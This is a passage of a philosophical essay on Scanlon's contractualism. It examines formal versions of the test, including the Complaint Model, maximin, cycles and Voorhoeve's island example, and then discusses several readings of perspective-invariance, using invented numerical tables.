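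The same reasoning does not rule out a duty to save someone drowning in a pond, because being rescued is worth just as much when everyone has a duty to rescue, and the burden on the rescuer is small. Scanlon's approach therefore leaves room for heavy duties to help, but each has to be examined by asking whether people's reasons for wanting to be able to demand that kind of help are stronger than their reasons for wanting to be free of the demand. He accepts that some of these duties may be quite demanding, and even sees this as an advantage, since it explains why many people feel that morality requires more of them than they usually acknowledge. He suggests that famine troubles us because we owe the victims more help when helping would require so little of us, and not simply because their suffering is bad.

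Appealing to one's wish to be free of demands may seem selfish. Scanlon answers that this wish does not automatically prevail, because we must consider it alongside other people's wish to be able to rely on help. He also denies that each person can settle the matter by asking which protection she would prefer for herself, since choosing for oneself is different from legislating for everyone.

The reply about undermining depends on which alternative principles are on the list. Consider a principle that requires people to give up an organ when someone else would gain many more years from it, but protects organs that have already been transplanted. White could count on his extra years under this principle, so the effect that weakened his case is gone. Grey would still have a serious objection, because people have strong reason to want secure possession of the organs they were born with. We would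 then have to compare Grey's security with White's years of life.

Murphy, a legal and political philosopher, rejects the appeal to general effects altogether. Real legislators can consider the effects a law would have because enforcement and acceptance ensure that most people will comply. Murphy argues that someone thinking about morality has no reason to assume any particular level of acceptance, so the effects a principle would have if people accepted it are not morally relevant. In Case One, on this view, the insecurity people would feel in an imaginary society where others could claim their organs cannot excuse Grey from helping White now. Scanlon could reply that people actually rely on a norm that lets them keep their organs, so the insecurity would be real. But that would make Grey's entitlement depend on his society's norms, and most people would think he had it whatever those norms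 were.

Scanlon raises another difficulty. It seems clear that Grey may keep his organ, but much less clear how people's reasons for wanting secure possession of their organs compare with their reasons for wanting to be able to demand one when they need it. Where the limits of a duty to give aid are uncertain, we should expect to be uncertain about the reasons too. But in Grey's case we are surer of the verdict than of the reasons that are supposed to explain it, and Scanlon concedes that this may cast doubt on his account of what morality is about.

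Scanlon defends the test by asking what the alternative would be. One alternative is Thomson's view that Grey's entitlement does not depend on the strength of anyone's conflicting reasons. But White can then ask why he should accept that entitlement as a justification for letting him die. Another possibility is that people judging Grey's case are only interpreting the standards their society generally accepts. They value the protection these standards give and would like to believe that everyone has reason to accept them. Contractualism would then be an attempt to make that belief true by revising the standards so that they do depend on each person's reasons.

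An explanation can be correct even if it is less obvious than the thing it explains. Scanlon's method also allows us to revise a judgment about whether a reason is sufficient when it conflicts with a moral conviction we are unwilling to give up. But such revisions limit what a formal check of Case One could establish. Suppose we record White's reason as "not sufficient" only because we are already certain that Grey may keep his organ. The argument would still pass a derivation check, but it would give us no new reason to believe its conclusion, because we used that conclusion to choose the input.

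## What happens when the test is written as a formula?

Scanlon leaves the comparison of objections to judgment, but other philosophers have tried to express some of that judgment in arithmetic. They have to assume that objections have sizes, although Scanlon doubts that reasons have weights at all. The assumption is still worth making for the sake of argument, because a formula exposes gaps that are easy to miss in prose, and some of those gaps remain when we take the numbers away.

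The best-known formula is the Complaint Model. Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, reports that philosophers generally credit it to Parfit, who developed it from a few remarks in Scanlon's 1982 essay. The model compares each objection with only the strongest one on the other side, so it fits Scanlon's theory as it stood before his 2025 revision.

### The strongest-objection rule

Suppose a number uᵢ(X) measures how well person i's life goes under principle X. Person i's objection to X, when the alternative is Y, is then what i loses by living under X instead of Y, which is uᵢ(Y) − uᵢ(X), or zero if that number is negative. The strongest-objection rule compares the largest objection anyone has to X with the largest anyone has to Y, and selects the principle whose largest objection is smaller.

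The numbers in this table, like those in the later ones, are invented to show how the rules behave.

| Principle | Person 1 | Person 2 | Lowest level | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Under P, Person 1 loses 1 compared with Q. Under Q, Person 2 loses 6 compared with P. The strongest-objection rule therefore selects P.

People often confuse this rule with maximin, which selects the principle whose lowest level is highest. Maximin selects Q, because its lowest level is 3 rather than 2. Under both rules, the choice depends on a single person. Under maximin that is whoever is worst off, while under the strongest-objection rule it is whoever has most at stake, who in this case is the better-off person.

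The two rules are easy to confuse because a small change turns one into the other. If we measured everyone's objection from the same fixed point, say 10, the person with the lowest level under any principle would have the strongest objection to it, and the rule would be maximin. The rules differ only because the Complaint Model compares each person's level with what *that same person* would have had under the alternative.

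Adding up everyone's levels is a different rule again, but it can disagree with the strongest-objection rule only when more than two people are affected. If one person gains and one loses, the larger change determines both which total is higher and which objection is stronger, so the two rules agree. But suppose one principle leaves one person at 0 and ten people at 6, while another leaves all eleven at 5. The totals are 60 and 55, so the sum selects the first principle. Compared with the alternative, the first principle leaves one person worse off by 5, while the second leaves ten people worse off by 1 each. The strongest-objection rule selects the second principle because it compares objections individually and does not add the ten smaller ones together.

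Plain subtraction ignores how well off a person already is, and Voorhoeve shows how to correct for this. In his example, a town council can improve a park where Bob walks his dog or remove an old wall that blocks Ann's view of the ocean. If the council improves the park, Ann's well-being is 49 and Bob's is 52. If it removes the wall, Ann's is 79 and Bob's is 48. Leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, selects the park, so Ann forgoes 30 units to spare Bob a loss of 4. In his 1982 remarks, Scanlon tried to avoid this result without adding up benefits, and the strongest-objection rule does avoid it.

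Now suppose Bob is very badly off, at 4 with the park and 0 without it, while Ann's levels stay the same. His loss is still 4, but it seems to matter more. Voorhoeve therefore replaces each level with its "moral value", which rises more slowly as a person becomes better off. He illustrates this with the square root. Using square roots, Ann's objection to the park is 1.9 in both cases. Bob's objection to removing the wall is 0.3 when he is comfortable and 2 when he is badly off, so the council should remove the wall in the first case and improve the park in the second.

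The second result depends on the exact curve. If we raise each level to the power of 0.6 instead of 0.5, Ann's objection becomes 3.4 and Bob's 2.3, and the wall should go after all. Both calculations would pass a derivation check. To choose between them, we would have to answer the moral question the council started with, which is how much more a unit matters to someone in Bob's position.

### A formula without an alternative in it

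A recent attempt to model contractualism computationally ends up with maximin. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat ethical theories as different ways of spending limited computing resources. An agent must decide how many individuals and relationships to represent separately, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to trace the consequences, which they call depth. They describe contractualism as a strategy with low breadth and high depth. A contractualist agent, in their model, chooses the course of action with the highest value of

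minᵥ Σₜ γᵗ Uᵥ(s(t)), with t running from 0 to H.

In this formula, v is a represented individual, Uᵥ(s(t)) is that individual's share of welfare at step t, H is the number of steps considered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later welfare count for less. We add up each individual's discounted welfare and judge the action by the lowest total.

Kanwal and colleagues introduce the formula by saying that people often model contractualism through the "strongest reasonable objection". But an objection is to one option rather than another, and the formula includes no alternative, so it cannot measure what anyone loses. With a single time step, it selects Q over P, even though Person 2's objection to Q is six times as large as Person 1's objection to P.

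Other parts of the model fit poorly with Scanlon's test too. Under that test, anyone's reasonable objection counts. But if an agent saves effort by representing only a few people, those left out cannot affect the minimum, however badly the action treats them. Discounting also shrinks objections to delayed harms. With γ at 0.9, a harm ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same harm now.

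The framework also scores every theory by its "regret", the amount by which its choices fall short of the greatest discounted total of welfare. In the example of the eleven people, suppose there is a single time step and total welfare is the sum of their levels. An agent who gives everyone 5 then has a regret of 5, because the total is 55 and the other option's total is 60. A contractualist would say that this agent made no mistake. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not defending any particular ethical theory, and they call their models of the theories schematic and "caricatures". That disclaimer is enough for a paper about how much computation the theories require, but a decision procedure built from the formula would not be contractualist.

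The repair is to choose the action that makes the largest individual shortfall as small as possible. An individual's shortfall under an action is the highest total that any available action would have given them, minus the total that this action gives them. The formula then takes the alternatives into account again, but it also has a difficulty that maximin does not.

### Going round in a circle

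The difficulty appears once there are three principles to compare.

| Principle | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Between a and b, the rule selects a, because Person 1 loses 3 under b and nobody loses more than 2 under a. Between b and c, it selects b, because Person 2 loses 3 under c and nobody loses more than 2 under b. Between a and c, it selects c, because Person 3 loses 4 under a and nobody loses more than 1 under c, even though the rule selects a over b and b over c.

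The effect on Scanlon's test depends on when an objection is strong enough to reject a principle. According to Suikkanen, people can reasonably reject the principles they live under if there is an alternative to which no one has an equally serious objection. If we measure objections as losses against that alternative, all three principles fail. Person 1 can reject b by pointing to a, Person 2 can reject c by pointing to b, and Person 3 can reject a by pointing to c.

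Suikkanen speaks of the burdens of living under a principle, and a burden might have the same size whatever we compare it with. Each principle would then have a single number, the size of its heaviest burden, and a ranking by single numbers cannot form a cycle. Maximin and the sum avoid cycles for the same reason, and here both select c. So the cycle comes from the feature that made the Complaint Model attractive, its attention to what each person stands to lose.

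The economist Bertil Tungodden constructed a similar cycle and concluded that we should abandon the model because it violates transitivity, the requirement that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Voorhoeve thinks this begs the question. He argues that if losses matter morally, a compared with b is a different option from a compared with c, because people lose different things in the two comparisons. No option then appears in two comparisons, so transitivity does not apply. Voorhoeve takes this way of distinguishing options from the philosopher John Broome.

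This shows that the model isn't inconsistent, but I doubt it helps a contractualist much. People live under a, not under "a compared with b", and Scanlon's test is supposed to tell them whether a principle permitting what they do can be reasonably rejected.

### Measuring from each person's best option

We can avoid the circle by comparing all the principles at once. Each person's objection to a principle is then the gap between what they get under it and the most they would get under any of the principles. In the example, the most each person could get is 5 for Person 1, 7 for Person 2, and 6 for Person 3.

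| Principle | Person 1's objection | Person 2's objection | Person 3's objection | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Principles b and c tie at 3, so we look at the second-strongest objections, which are 2 and 1. The winner is c.

If a, which nobody was going to choose, is removed, the most Person 1 could have had drops from 5 to 4. His objection to b then shrinks from 3 to 2, and no one else has a larger one. Person 2's objection to c is still 3, so the winner changes from c to b, even though nobody's life under either option has changed.

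Voorhoeve accepts that this can happen and calls it inconvenient. A decision-maker using the model has to compare all the options at once, and cannot first make a shortlist or eliminate options by comparing them in pairs. Voorhoeve does not think this disqualifies the model, because a person's loss depends on what other options were available.

That seems a reasonable answer for a council choosing between a park and a view. It is less satisfactory for Scanlon, because his alternatives are all the principles people might live under, and we have no list of those. The deciding objection also seems odd. Person 1 objects to b because he would have had 5 under a. But a is the principle with the strongest objection against it, and he could have had his 5 only at Person 3's expense, so it is hard to see why his objection should count against b.

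We might therefore strike out the worst principle, a, and measure again. This gives us b, whereas measuring once gives us c, and Scanlon's wording does not specify which procedure to follow. So a derivation check needs a list of people's levels under each principle, the list of alternatives, and an explicit rule for which alternatives can support an objection.

### Nine hundred islanders

Voorhoeve rejects the Complaint Model mainly for a reason unrelated to cycles. He imagines 900 people, called One to Nine Hundred, spread along the coast of a round island. They all have a disease that worsens every day. Treatment stops the decline but does not reverse it, and each day of delay is equally bad. The coastal road is one-way, and it takes a day to drive from each person to the next.

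The doctors can take one of two roads from the centre. If they take Alpha, they treat One on day 1, Two on day 2, and so on until they reach Nine Hundred on day 900. If they take Omega, they treat Nine Hundred on day 2, One on day 3, and so on, finishing on day 901. Nine Hundred would wait 898 days longer with Alpha, while everybody else would wait 2 days longer with Omega, so the strongest-objection rule selects Omega.

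But with Omega, the wait is one day longer at every place in the queue, from the first person treated, who waits 2 days instead of 1, to the last, who waits 901 instead of 900. Under both maximin and the sum, the doctors would take Alpha, and Voorhoeve thinks that is clearly right.

He considers two repairs. David Brink proposed adding up smaller complaints when they are close enough in size to the largest one, but 2 days is far less than 898, so Brink's version still selects Omega. The second repair adds up all the complaints, however small. It selects Alpha, but minimizing total loss is the same as maximizing total moral value. This turns the model back into the view it was supposed to replace, prioritarianism, which adds up benefits after giving extra weight to those of the worse off.

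A contractualist might question how the example identifies people. It treats Nine Hundred as a single standpoint across both roads. But Scanlon's standpoints are types of position, and a place in the queue is also a type of position. Whoever holds a given place waits one day longer with Omega, so if we count places as standpoints, none of them gives rise to an objection to Alpha, and the same rule selects Alpha. The formula therefore gives opposite answers depending on what we count as a standpoint, and it doesn't determine which description is right.

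Voorhoeve favours looking at places. He argues that where anyone could end up in the queue is pure luck, so nobody has a claim to a particular place. But he recognises that, for Scanlon, whether people could reject a distribution would then depend only on how good each place in it was, not on what any individual stood to lose. That removes the feature that distinguished the rule from maximin.

Voorhoeve is less sure about a version in which a new road, Psi, reaches Nine Hundred on day 1. The doctors then treat One on day 2 and finish with Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine on day 900. The places are exactly as good as with Alpha, but Nine Hundred gains 899 days and the other 899 people each lose one. People he discussed it with disagreed about whether the doctors must take Psi or may take either road.

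His example can be extended to answer a natural defence against cycles. The defence is that the Greater Burden Claim is about burdens that are *much* greater, so perhaps small differences should not be enough for rejection. If we require a difference of more than 1 in the example with a, b and c, the cycle breaks because only a can be rejected.

But suppose there is a direct road to every islander. On Psi, Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine is last, and he can ask the doctors to start with him instead. He gains 899 days and everyone else loses one. Whoever is last after that can make the same request. After 900 such changes, counting the one from Alpha to Psi, the doctors are back at Alpha, and at each step the strongest objection to staying put was 899 times as large as the strongest objection to moving on. However large a difference we demand, a long enough queue will produce a circle. We can prevent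 the circle by measuring each person's objection from their best option. Everyone could have been first, and each road makes somebody wait 899 days longer than if they had been, so all 900 roads tie.

### "Any" set of principles

So the formula can leave us with no acceptable principle or with several, and whether an act is wrong under Scanlon's test then depends on what "any" means. In the 1998 formulation, wrong acts are those "disallowed by any set of principles" that nobody could reasonably reject. "Any" can mean "every", as in "any child could do this", or "at least one", as in "call me if any child is missing". The two readings agree only if there is exactly one such set.

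| Sets that no one could reasonably reject | If "any" means "every" | If "any" means "at least one" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every act is wrong | No act is wrong |
| Exactly one | Acts it forbids are wrong | Acts it forbids are wrong |
| Several that disagree | Only acts that all of them forbid are wrong | Acts that at least one of them forbids are wrong |

The top row follows from ordinary logic. If no sets survive, it is trivially true that every surviving set forbids the act, just as it is trivially true that all of an only child's sisters are doctors. Keeping a promise and breaking it would then both be wrong.

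Voorhoeve collects several of Scanlon's wordings, and they do not all have the same structure. In a 2003 summary, an act is wrong just in case any principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. On the "every" reading of the 1998 formula, an act is wrong just in case every surviving set of principles forbids it. The two are equivalent if every set of principles either permits or forbids every act, because all the surviving sets then forbid an act exactly when no set permitting it survives. If a principle can leave an act neither permitted nor forbidden, the two wordings can give different verdicts.

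The word "any" is still ambiguous in the 2025 manuscript. Scanlon says in one place that an act is wrong "only if any principle that permitted it" could be rejected, and in another that it is wrong "if any principle that permitted it" could be. Taken alone, the second phrase could easily mean that an act is wrong if even one rejectable principle permits it, which would make telling the truth wrong. The two phrases make sense together only if "any" means "every". Suikkanen avoids the word by writing of "the set of principles no one could reasonably reject", but this assumes that there is exactly one such set.

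When several sets survive, the "every" reading has a loophole. Suppose there are two acceptable ways to care for the old. Under one, adult children look after their parents and pay low taxes. Under the other, they pay high taxes and the state provides the care. Someone could neglect his parents, which the tax-funded scheme permits, and also refuse to pay the higher tax, which the family scheme permits. Neither act is forbidden by both schemes, so neither is wrong on this reading, although no acceptable scheme would let him do both.

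Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices closes this loophole where a society has already adopted one of the schemes. Where none is in place, people have to help establish one, but his argument does not "legislate" which one to choose. This is sensible, but it means that the scheme is chosen by society and not by the formula, so someone checking a verdict would need to know which practices people actually follow.

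### One life vest

*Contractualism: Scanlon*, a 2023 course handout on his book, summarises a case Scanlon discusses in which no principle seems to pass the test. After a shipwreck, one person could survive by taking a life vest from another by force. A principle permitting this seems unreasonable to the person who has the vest, and one forbidding it seems unreasonable to the person who would drown.

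If survival counts as 1, drowning counts as 0, and taking the vest always succeeds when permitted, each principle faces an objection of size 1. If an objection must be stronger than the opposing one to justify rejection, neither principle can be rejected, and taking the vest is permissible. If an equally strong objection is enough, both principles can be rejected. According to the handout, the only moral course then appears to be for both people to drown voluntarily. Under the formula, even that would be wrong, because either person could reject a principle that let the vest float away.

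According to the handout, Scanlon considers two possible responses. One is that there may be a threshold of burden above which a person can reject any principle that imposes it, however great the burden on others. He does not accept this. Such a threshold would explain why both principles seem rejectable, but it would not show that either of them passes the test.

His other suggestion is a principle that lets each person struggle for his or her own survival. It treats the two alike, because it allows one to grab the vest and the other to hold on to it. If no one could reasonably reject this principle, then both taking the vest and resisting are permissible. The apparent paradox arose because the list of principles left this one out.

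Whether the formula gives the same result depends on how we count chances. Suppose each person has an even chance of winning the struggle, and an even chance of surviving counts as 0.5. If we measure an objection by how far a person falls short of their best option, the strongest objection to the new principle is 0.5 and the strongest objection to each of the others is 1, so the new principle wins. If we instead measure objections after we know who drowns, the loser's objection to the new principle is 1, and all three principles tie.

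Scanlon's suggestion also has to be better than drawing lots for the vest. Drawing lots treats the two people just as equally, and it avoids a fight in which the stronger person has the advantage or the vest is lost. If fighting left each of them with only a 0.3 chance of survival, the strongest objection to it would be 0.7, against 0.5 for drawing lots. To defend the right to struggle, Scanlon would need a reason why people could reject a duty to abide by the draw. The obvious reason is that nobody who loses can reasonably be asked to give up the vest and drown, but that sounds very much like the threshold he declined to accept.

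## What would it mean for a verdict to hold from every perspective?

Each of the two people struggling over the life vest could easily think that the other should obviously let go. Scanlon wants his test to give a verdict that holds for both. The verdict must stay the same whichever affected person's position we judge it from, a requirement we can call perspective-invariance.

In his 1982 essay, Scanlon treats changing places as only a rough guide. If you would not accept a justification in the other person's position, you probably do not really think it sufficient. He suggests that this is why forms of the Golden Rule appear in so many moral systems and religions. But he agrees with Kant that people's points of view may be irreconcilable if we take them just as they are. A justification that everyone could agree to will treat some of how each of us sees things as bias.

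So perspective-invariance can't require everyone's first reactions to match. It could require at least four other things, and a verdict can meet one of these requirements while failing another. The labels in this table are not Scanlon's.

| Reading | What we vary | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Who occupies which position | The chosen principle |
| Genericness | Personal details that the description of the standpoints leaves out | The verdict |
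| Convergence | Which affected person runs the test | The verdict |
| Role-taking | Which position a single judge imagines being in | The verdict |

### Swapping people

Anonymity comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to make one choice from many people's preferences or levels of well-being. We exchange the people's names in a table of levels, making the same exchange under every principle. A rule is anonymous if such an exchange never changes which principle it selects.

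The two principles in the earlier table are P = (2, 10) and Q = (3, 4), where the first number is Person 1's level. After the swap they become P = (10, 2) and Q = (4, 3). The strongest objection to P is still 1 and the strongest to Q is still 6, although different people now have them, so the strongest-objection rule selects P both times. The rule "do whatever is best for Person 1" selects Q before the swap and P after it, so it is not anonymous.

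Anonymity rules out favouritism towards named individuals, but it does not single out contractualism. Utilitarian addition and maximin are also anonymous, because swapping who has which level changes neither the total nor the minimum. The absurd rule of choosing whichever principle leaves people most unequal is anonymous for the same reason.

A principle can satisfy anonymity and still favour one position over another. Suppose a principle lets landowners take their tenants' harvest whenever they like. If a landowner and a tenant change places completely, the principle stays the same, and the new landowner may take the new tenant's harvest. The principle is wrong because anyone in the tenant's position has a strong reason to reject it, and swapping names does not reveal that reason.

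The requirement would be too strong if we let people change places under one principle but not the other. Two principles would then have to tie whenever they offered the same list of levels, no matter who got which level.

| Principle | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| N | 2 | 1 | 3 |

M and N each put one person at 3, one at 2 and one at 1. Their totals and lowest levels are equal, so they tie under both the sum and maximin. The strongest-objection rule selects N, because Person 3 loses 2 under M and nobody loses more than 1 under N. (The island road Psi, which moved one patient from last place to first, is a larger example.) So the strengthened requirement excludes the strongest-objection rule, which philosophers designed to express contractualism, and keeps the utilitarian sum.

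### Putting people on the same scale

Exchanging two people's levels makes sense only if the numbers mean the same for both, and anonymity does not establish that they do. Suppose we record Person 1's well-being in units a tenth the size, like switching from centimetres to millimetres, so that all her numbers are ten times as large. P is now (20, 10) and Q is (30, 4). Person 1's objection to P has grown from 1 to 10, while Person 2's objection to Q is still 6. The strongest-objection rule now selects Q, even though neither person's well-being has changed.

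The rescaled table also passes the anonymity check, because the rule still selects Q if we swap the two people. A derivation check would not detect the mistake either, because the mistake is in the input numbers and the verdict follows correctly from them.

Different rules are vulnerable to different mistakes of this kind.

| Change to Person 1's numbers | Strongest-objection rule | Sum | Maximin |
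|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | P | Q |
| Multiply by 10 | Q | Q | P |
| Add 100 | P | P | P |

Adding 100 to Person 1's levels moves her zero point without changing what she gains or loses. This doesn't affect the strongest-objection rule or the sum, which need only a common unit, but it does affect maximin, which depends on who is worse off. Taking the square root of everyone's levels wouldn't change maximin's answer, because the lowest level would stay the lowest. It might change the strongest-objection rule's answer, because it shrinks differences between high levels more than differences between low ones.

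In his 1982 essay, Scanlon rejects using the strength of people's desires as the common unit. A man may want a perfectly straight hedge more than his neighbour wants a working smoke alarm, but it doesn't follow that his desire counts for more. According to Scanlon, how much a desire counts depends on a conception of "morally legitimate interests", which we reach by moral argument. That conception gives the modeller a common scale, but the scale is then another moral judgment that somebody has to check.

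Scanlon's yes-or-no judgments about sufficiency avoid arbitrary units, but they still require comparisons between people. When we ask whether Ben's reason for holding Ann to her promise is sufficient, given the stranger's need, we are comparing his reason with the stranger's. Since similar reasons must count equally, we have to decide which reasons are similar, and that depends on how we describe the positions people are in.

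### How finely to describe a position

Genericness requires a verdict to depend only on the standpoints in a situation and the generic reasons people have in each. Let d(x) be the description of a situation x that lists these standpoints and reasons. A verdict V is generic if V(x) = V(y) whenever d(x) = d(y).

A case in Scanlon's 1998 book shows how this differs from anonymity. A mother promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter does not want it but keeps quiet to spare her mother's feelings. If we use the levels of well-being the two will actually have, keeping the promise makes the mother worse off without benefiting the daughter. Any of the three rules will then allow the mother to break the promise, and swapping their names makes no difference. If we instead describe the daughter simply as a promisee, she has the reasons promisees generally have for wanting to rely on what others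 tell them, and the mother must keep the promise until her daughter releases her.

But "promisee who wants what was promised" is also a general description, and it does not fit the daughter. Scanlon's own verdict is close to what this description would give. He holds that if the mother learned that her daughter had no interest in the machine, the daughter could not insist on having it. *Generic Moral Grounding* disagrees, arguing that hearing this from a third party would not release the mother, because the third party might be wrong, and the daughter might have changed her mind or have some other reason for wanting the promise kept.

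This is the description problem. Scanlon's restriction to generic reasons still lets us describe people in many ways, because we can mention their aims, capabilities and the conditions in which they live, provided we do so "in general terms".

Describing standpoints too coarsely can hide a serious burden. Suppose a principle lets landlords leave a broken lift unrepaired for months. If the only standpoints are landlord and tenant, the tenant's objection seems to be the nuisance of climbing stairs. But a tenant who uses a wheelchair cannot leave her flat. Scanlon holds that a generic reason can exist even if only a few people in a standpoint have grounds for the complaint, but someone still has to think of that reason and list it.

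So we should split the standpoint and list wheelchair users separately. We could then keep adding details, such as living on the fifth floor, working at night and playing the cello, until the description fits exactly one person. Each added detail makes the requirement easier to meet. Once no two situations have the same description, every verdict satisfies the definition of genericness. Even "Mrs Hall always gets her way" would pass if we identified Mrs Hall by enough general features.

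*Generic Moral Grounding* considers several reasons why morality might stop at a fairly coarse level. One is that people need principles they can use, since they often can't find out what others want. But this may show only that someone who follows a simple rule in ignorance has an excuse. Another is that promising may work like a game, whose rules define the moves, but we can still ask whether a rule with one more exception would be better. A third is that it may be unfair to make some agents investigate more than others. In the sewing machine case, though, the mother is the one who would benefit from that kind of fairness, and it would be odd to bind her to a pointless promise out of fairness to her.

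The paper's own solution is to distinguish having an interest in something from taking an interest in it. Because promisees usually have an interest in assurance, the daughter can reasonably start caring about the sewing machine, and her mother can foresee that she might. The daughter benefits from being free to make up her own mind, even if she never comes to want the machine. Her interest in that freedom is her own and not just one that promisees have in general, so she can raise it as a personal reason.

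I find this convincing as an explanation of why people keep protections they happen not to need. It is less helpful to the tenant in the wheelchair, who has a burden the typical tenant lacks. In her case, it makes sense to split the standpoint and see whether any judgment of sufficiency changes. Using a wheelchair clearly changes whether a tenant's objection to the broken lift is sufficient, while playing the cello does not. The case of a tenant who is unusually sensitive to noise is harder, because we have to decide whether her neighbours must accommodate the difference at all, and we can't settle that with a rule for describing standpoints.

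### Several judges, or one judge with a good imagination

Even if we have settled the descriptions, we can ask whether everyone who runs the test gets the same answer. Convergence requires that Vⱼ, the verdict that affected person j reaches, be the same for every j.

Ann and Ben could both be impartial and still disagree about whether a reason is sufficient. Ann thinks the stranger's need is serious enough to release her from her promise, and she would still think so if she were the one waiting for help with the move. Ben thinks it is not, and he would still think that if he had made the promise.

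Under Gaus's test, two citizens could give different answers and both be right, but under Scanlon's everyone answers the same question. Ben's inconvenience gives only Ben a ground for rejection, but Ann can judge as well as he can whether that ground is *sufficient*, given the stranger's need. If they disagree, either at least one of them is mistaken or the question has no determinate answer and both should have said so.

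Agreement between perspectives does not make a verdict correct, just as the consent of very self-sacrificing people does not make a principle acceptable. A servant who has learned to regard her own exhaustion as unimportant may conclude, as her employer does, that he can wake her at any hour. They agree because they have made the same mistake about her reasons to object.

Convergence is also harder to define when several sets of principles are acceptable. Adams (2001) argues that if two complete sets are both reasonable, and adopting one means rejecting the other, it seems to follow that people can reasonably reject each of them. Two judges might then choose different sets without either being wrong, though we can expect them to agree that both sets are reasonable.

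Role-taking needs only one judge, who imagines being in each position in turn and checks that the verdict stays the same. Suppose the manager of a block of flats considers a principle that lets landlords warn tenants of fire by ringing a bell. He imagines being the landlord, then a tenant on the first floor, then a tenant on the fifth, and the principle seems fine to him each time. But one of the tenants is deaf, and when he imagined being in her flat, he imagined hearing the bell. His verdict passes the role-taking check, but he would abandon it after talking to her.

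Timmerman (2015), in *Contractualism and the Significance of Perspective-Taking*, distinguishes two kinds of perspective-taking. The manager could have imagined *himself* in her position, or he could have imagined being *her* in that position. Only the second takes her deafness into account. Parfit thought the second was also the more plausible way to read the Golden Rule. For Scanlon's test, though, the manager has to imagine someone with her generic reasons and leave out her particular tastes, which do not count, so he must first solve the description problem.

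Timmerman argues that contractualism explains better than its rivals why perspective-taking matters to moral judgment. If moral judgments are claims about the reasons people have in various situations, and we can recognise those reasons only by considering their perspectives, then someone who could not take up other perspectives could not make moral judgments. He denies that utilitarianism makes perspective-taking necessary in this way. We can sometimes tell which option promotes more welfare without imagining anyone's point of view, for instance by looking at figures. We may need to take up people's perspectives to understand what their well-being consists in, but Timmerman thinks this would follow from a particular theory of well-being, not from utilitarianism. He also distinguishes perspective-taking from empathy, since we can imagine how somebody feels without feeling it ourselves.

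The claim that we can recognise people's reasons *only* in this way seems too strong. The manager doesn't need to imagine deafness if his tenant tells him that she can't hear the bell. He may need some imagination to grasp how serious this is, but he learns of her reason mainly from what she tells him. Timmerman leaves open how reliable people are at perspective-taking. He cites the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues, who describe it as starting from one's own view and adjusting. If that is right, someone who adjusts too little will find the same verdict acceptable from every position because he is still judging from his own.

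Miščević (2018), in *Simulation and Thought Experiments. The Example of Contractualism*, proposes that contractualist thought experiments in political philosophy depend on the same capacity, probably through mental simulation. A philosopher's report that nobody could object to some arrangement therefore partly reflects which people the philosopher managed to imagine.

Some philosophers think contractualism privileges the perspective of victims, and so is not neutral between perspectives. Anyone can see that it would be terrible to torture a child or to destroy an ancient tree, but in Scanlon's 1998 book, only the torture wrongs someone. Unlike the tree, the child has an objection, even if others have to make it on the child's behalf. On this interpretation, Scanlon starts from the practice of justifying ourselves to those we affect, and a spectator's horror has no independent place in it.

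That seems right about who can object, but "victim" is a misleading word, because the promisor who would be bound and the rescuer who would have to jump into the pond can object too. Scanlon says in 1982 that we naturally look first at those who would do worst under a principle, since they are the most likely to have reasonable grounds for objecting, but he adds that their objections don't always win. In the 2025 manuscript, he complains that debates about demanding duties tend to be one-sided in the other direction, because asking how much morality may require people to sacrifice draws attention to those who are well enough off to make sacrifices and away from those who would have to live without the help.

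### Choosing for oneself and legislating for everyone

Because principles apply generally, the same person can occupy several positions over a lifetime. Under a principle about organs, for example, I might need an organ or be asked to give one. So it seems I could settle what others may demand of me by asking what I would choose for myself. If that worked, comparing one person's reasons with another's would become a matter of ordinary prudence, and we could stop worrying that judgments of sufficiency are moral judgments in disguise.

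Scanlon examines this idea in the 2025 manuscript by comparing two questions:

- *Q(intra):* Thinking of myself alone, is the benefit of being able to demand an organ a sufficient reason for me to give up my entitlement to keep my own?
- *Q(inter):* Is the benefit of being able to demand an organ a sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets potential donors keep theirs, given their reasons for wanting to keep them?

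Scanlon thinks that if the answer to Q(intra) is no, the answer to Q(inter) must also be no. If the trade would not be worth it even for me, I can hardly insist on it for everyone. But if the answer to Q(intra) is yes, the answer to Q(inter) may be no. It may be reasonable for me to make the trade and also reasonable for you to refuse it, because a person can have sufficient reason for either of two incompatible choices. If I reject the principle that lets people keep their organs, I take away an option that you have sufficient reason to prefer.

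In Q(inter), unlike in Q(intra), people therefore also have a reason to want to make this choice themselves. This reason arises only when both choices are reasonable, because if no sensible person would refuse the trade, there is no reasonable refusal to protect.

A voluntary organ pool illustrates the difference. Members would have to give an organ when another member needed it more, and could demand one in return. Someone who answers yes to Q(intra) has good reason to join, and someone who prefers to keep her organs can stay out. Joining is a choice for oneself, whereas making the pool compulsory is legislating for everyone. The voluntary pool may not be enough for those who need it, because if only people who expect to fall ill join, it will have few healthy organs to offer. Those who need it therefore have a reason to want a compulsory scheme, and others have to take that reason into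 account.

Scanlon's inference from one no to the other is less secure than it looks. He says that each individual is both a potential benefactor and a potential beneficiary, and so has the same reasons for accepting or rejecting the principle. But someone with an inherited disease that will destroy her kidneys and prevent her from ever donating one has almost nothing to lose by the trade. Her answer to Q(intra) is clearly yes, even if nearly everyone else's is no. Her reasons are the same as everyone else's only if she is described coarsely, for example as a "person who might need or give an organ".

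Scanlon concludes that we lose the reassurance we would have had if the two questions always had the same answer. Q(inter) may just be a harder question about which reasons are sufficient, and he does not conclude that it is a moral question. But we cannot answer it by finding out what a prudent person would choose.

### Behind the veil

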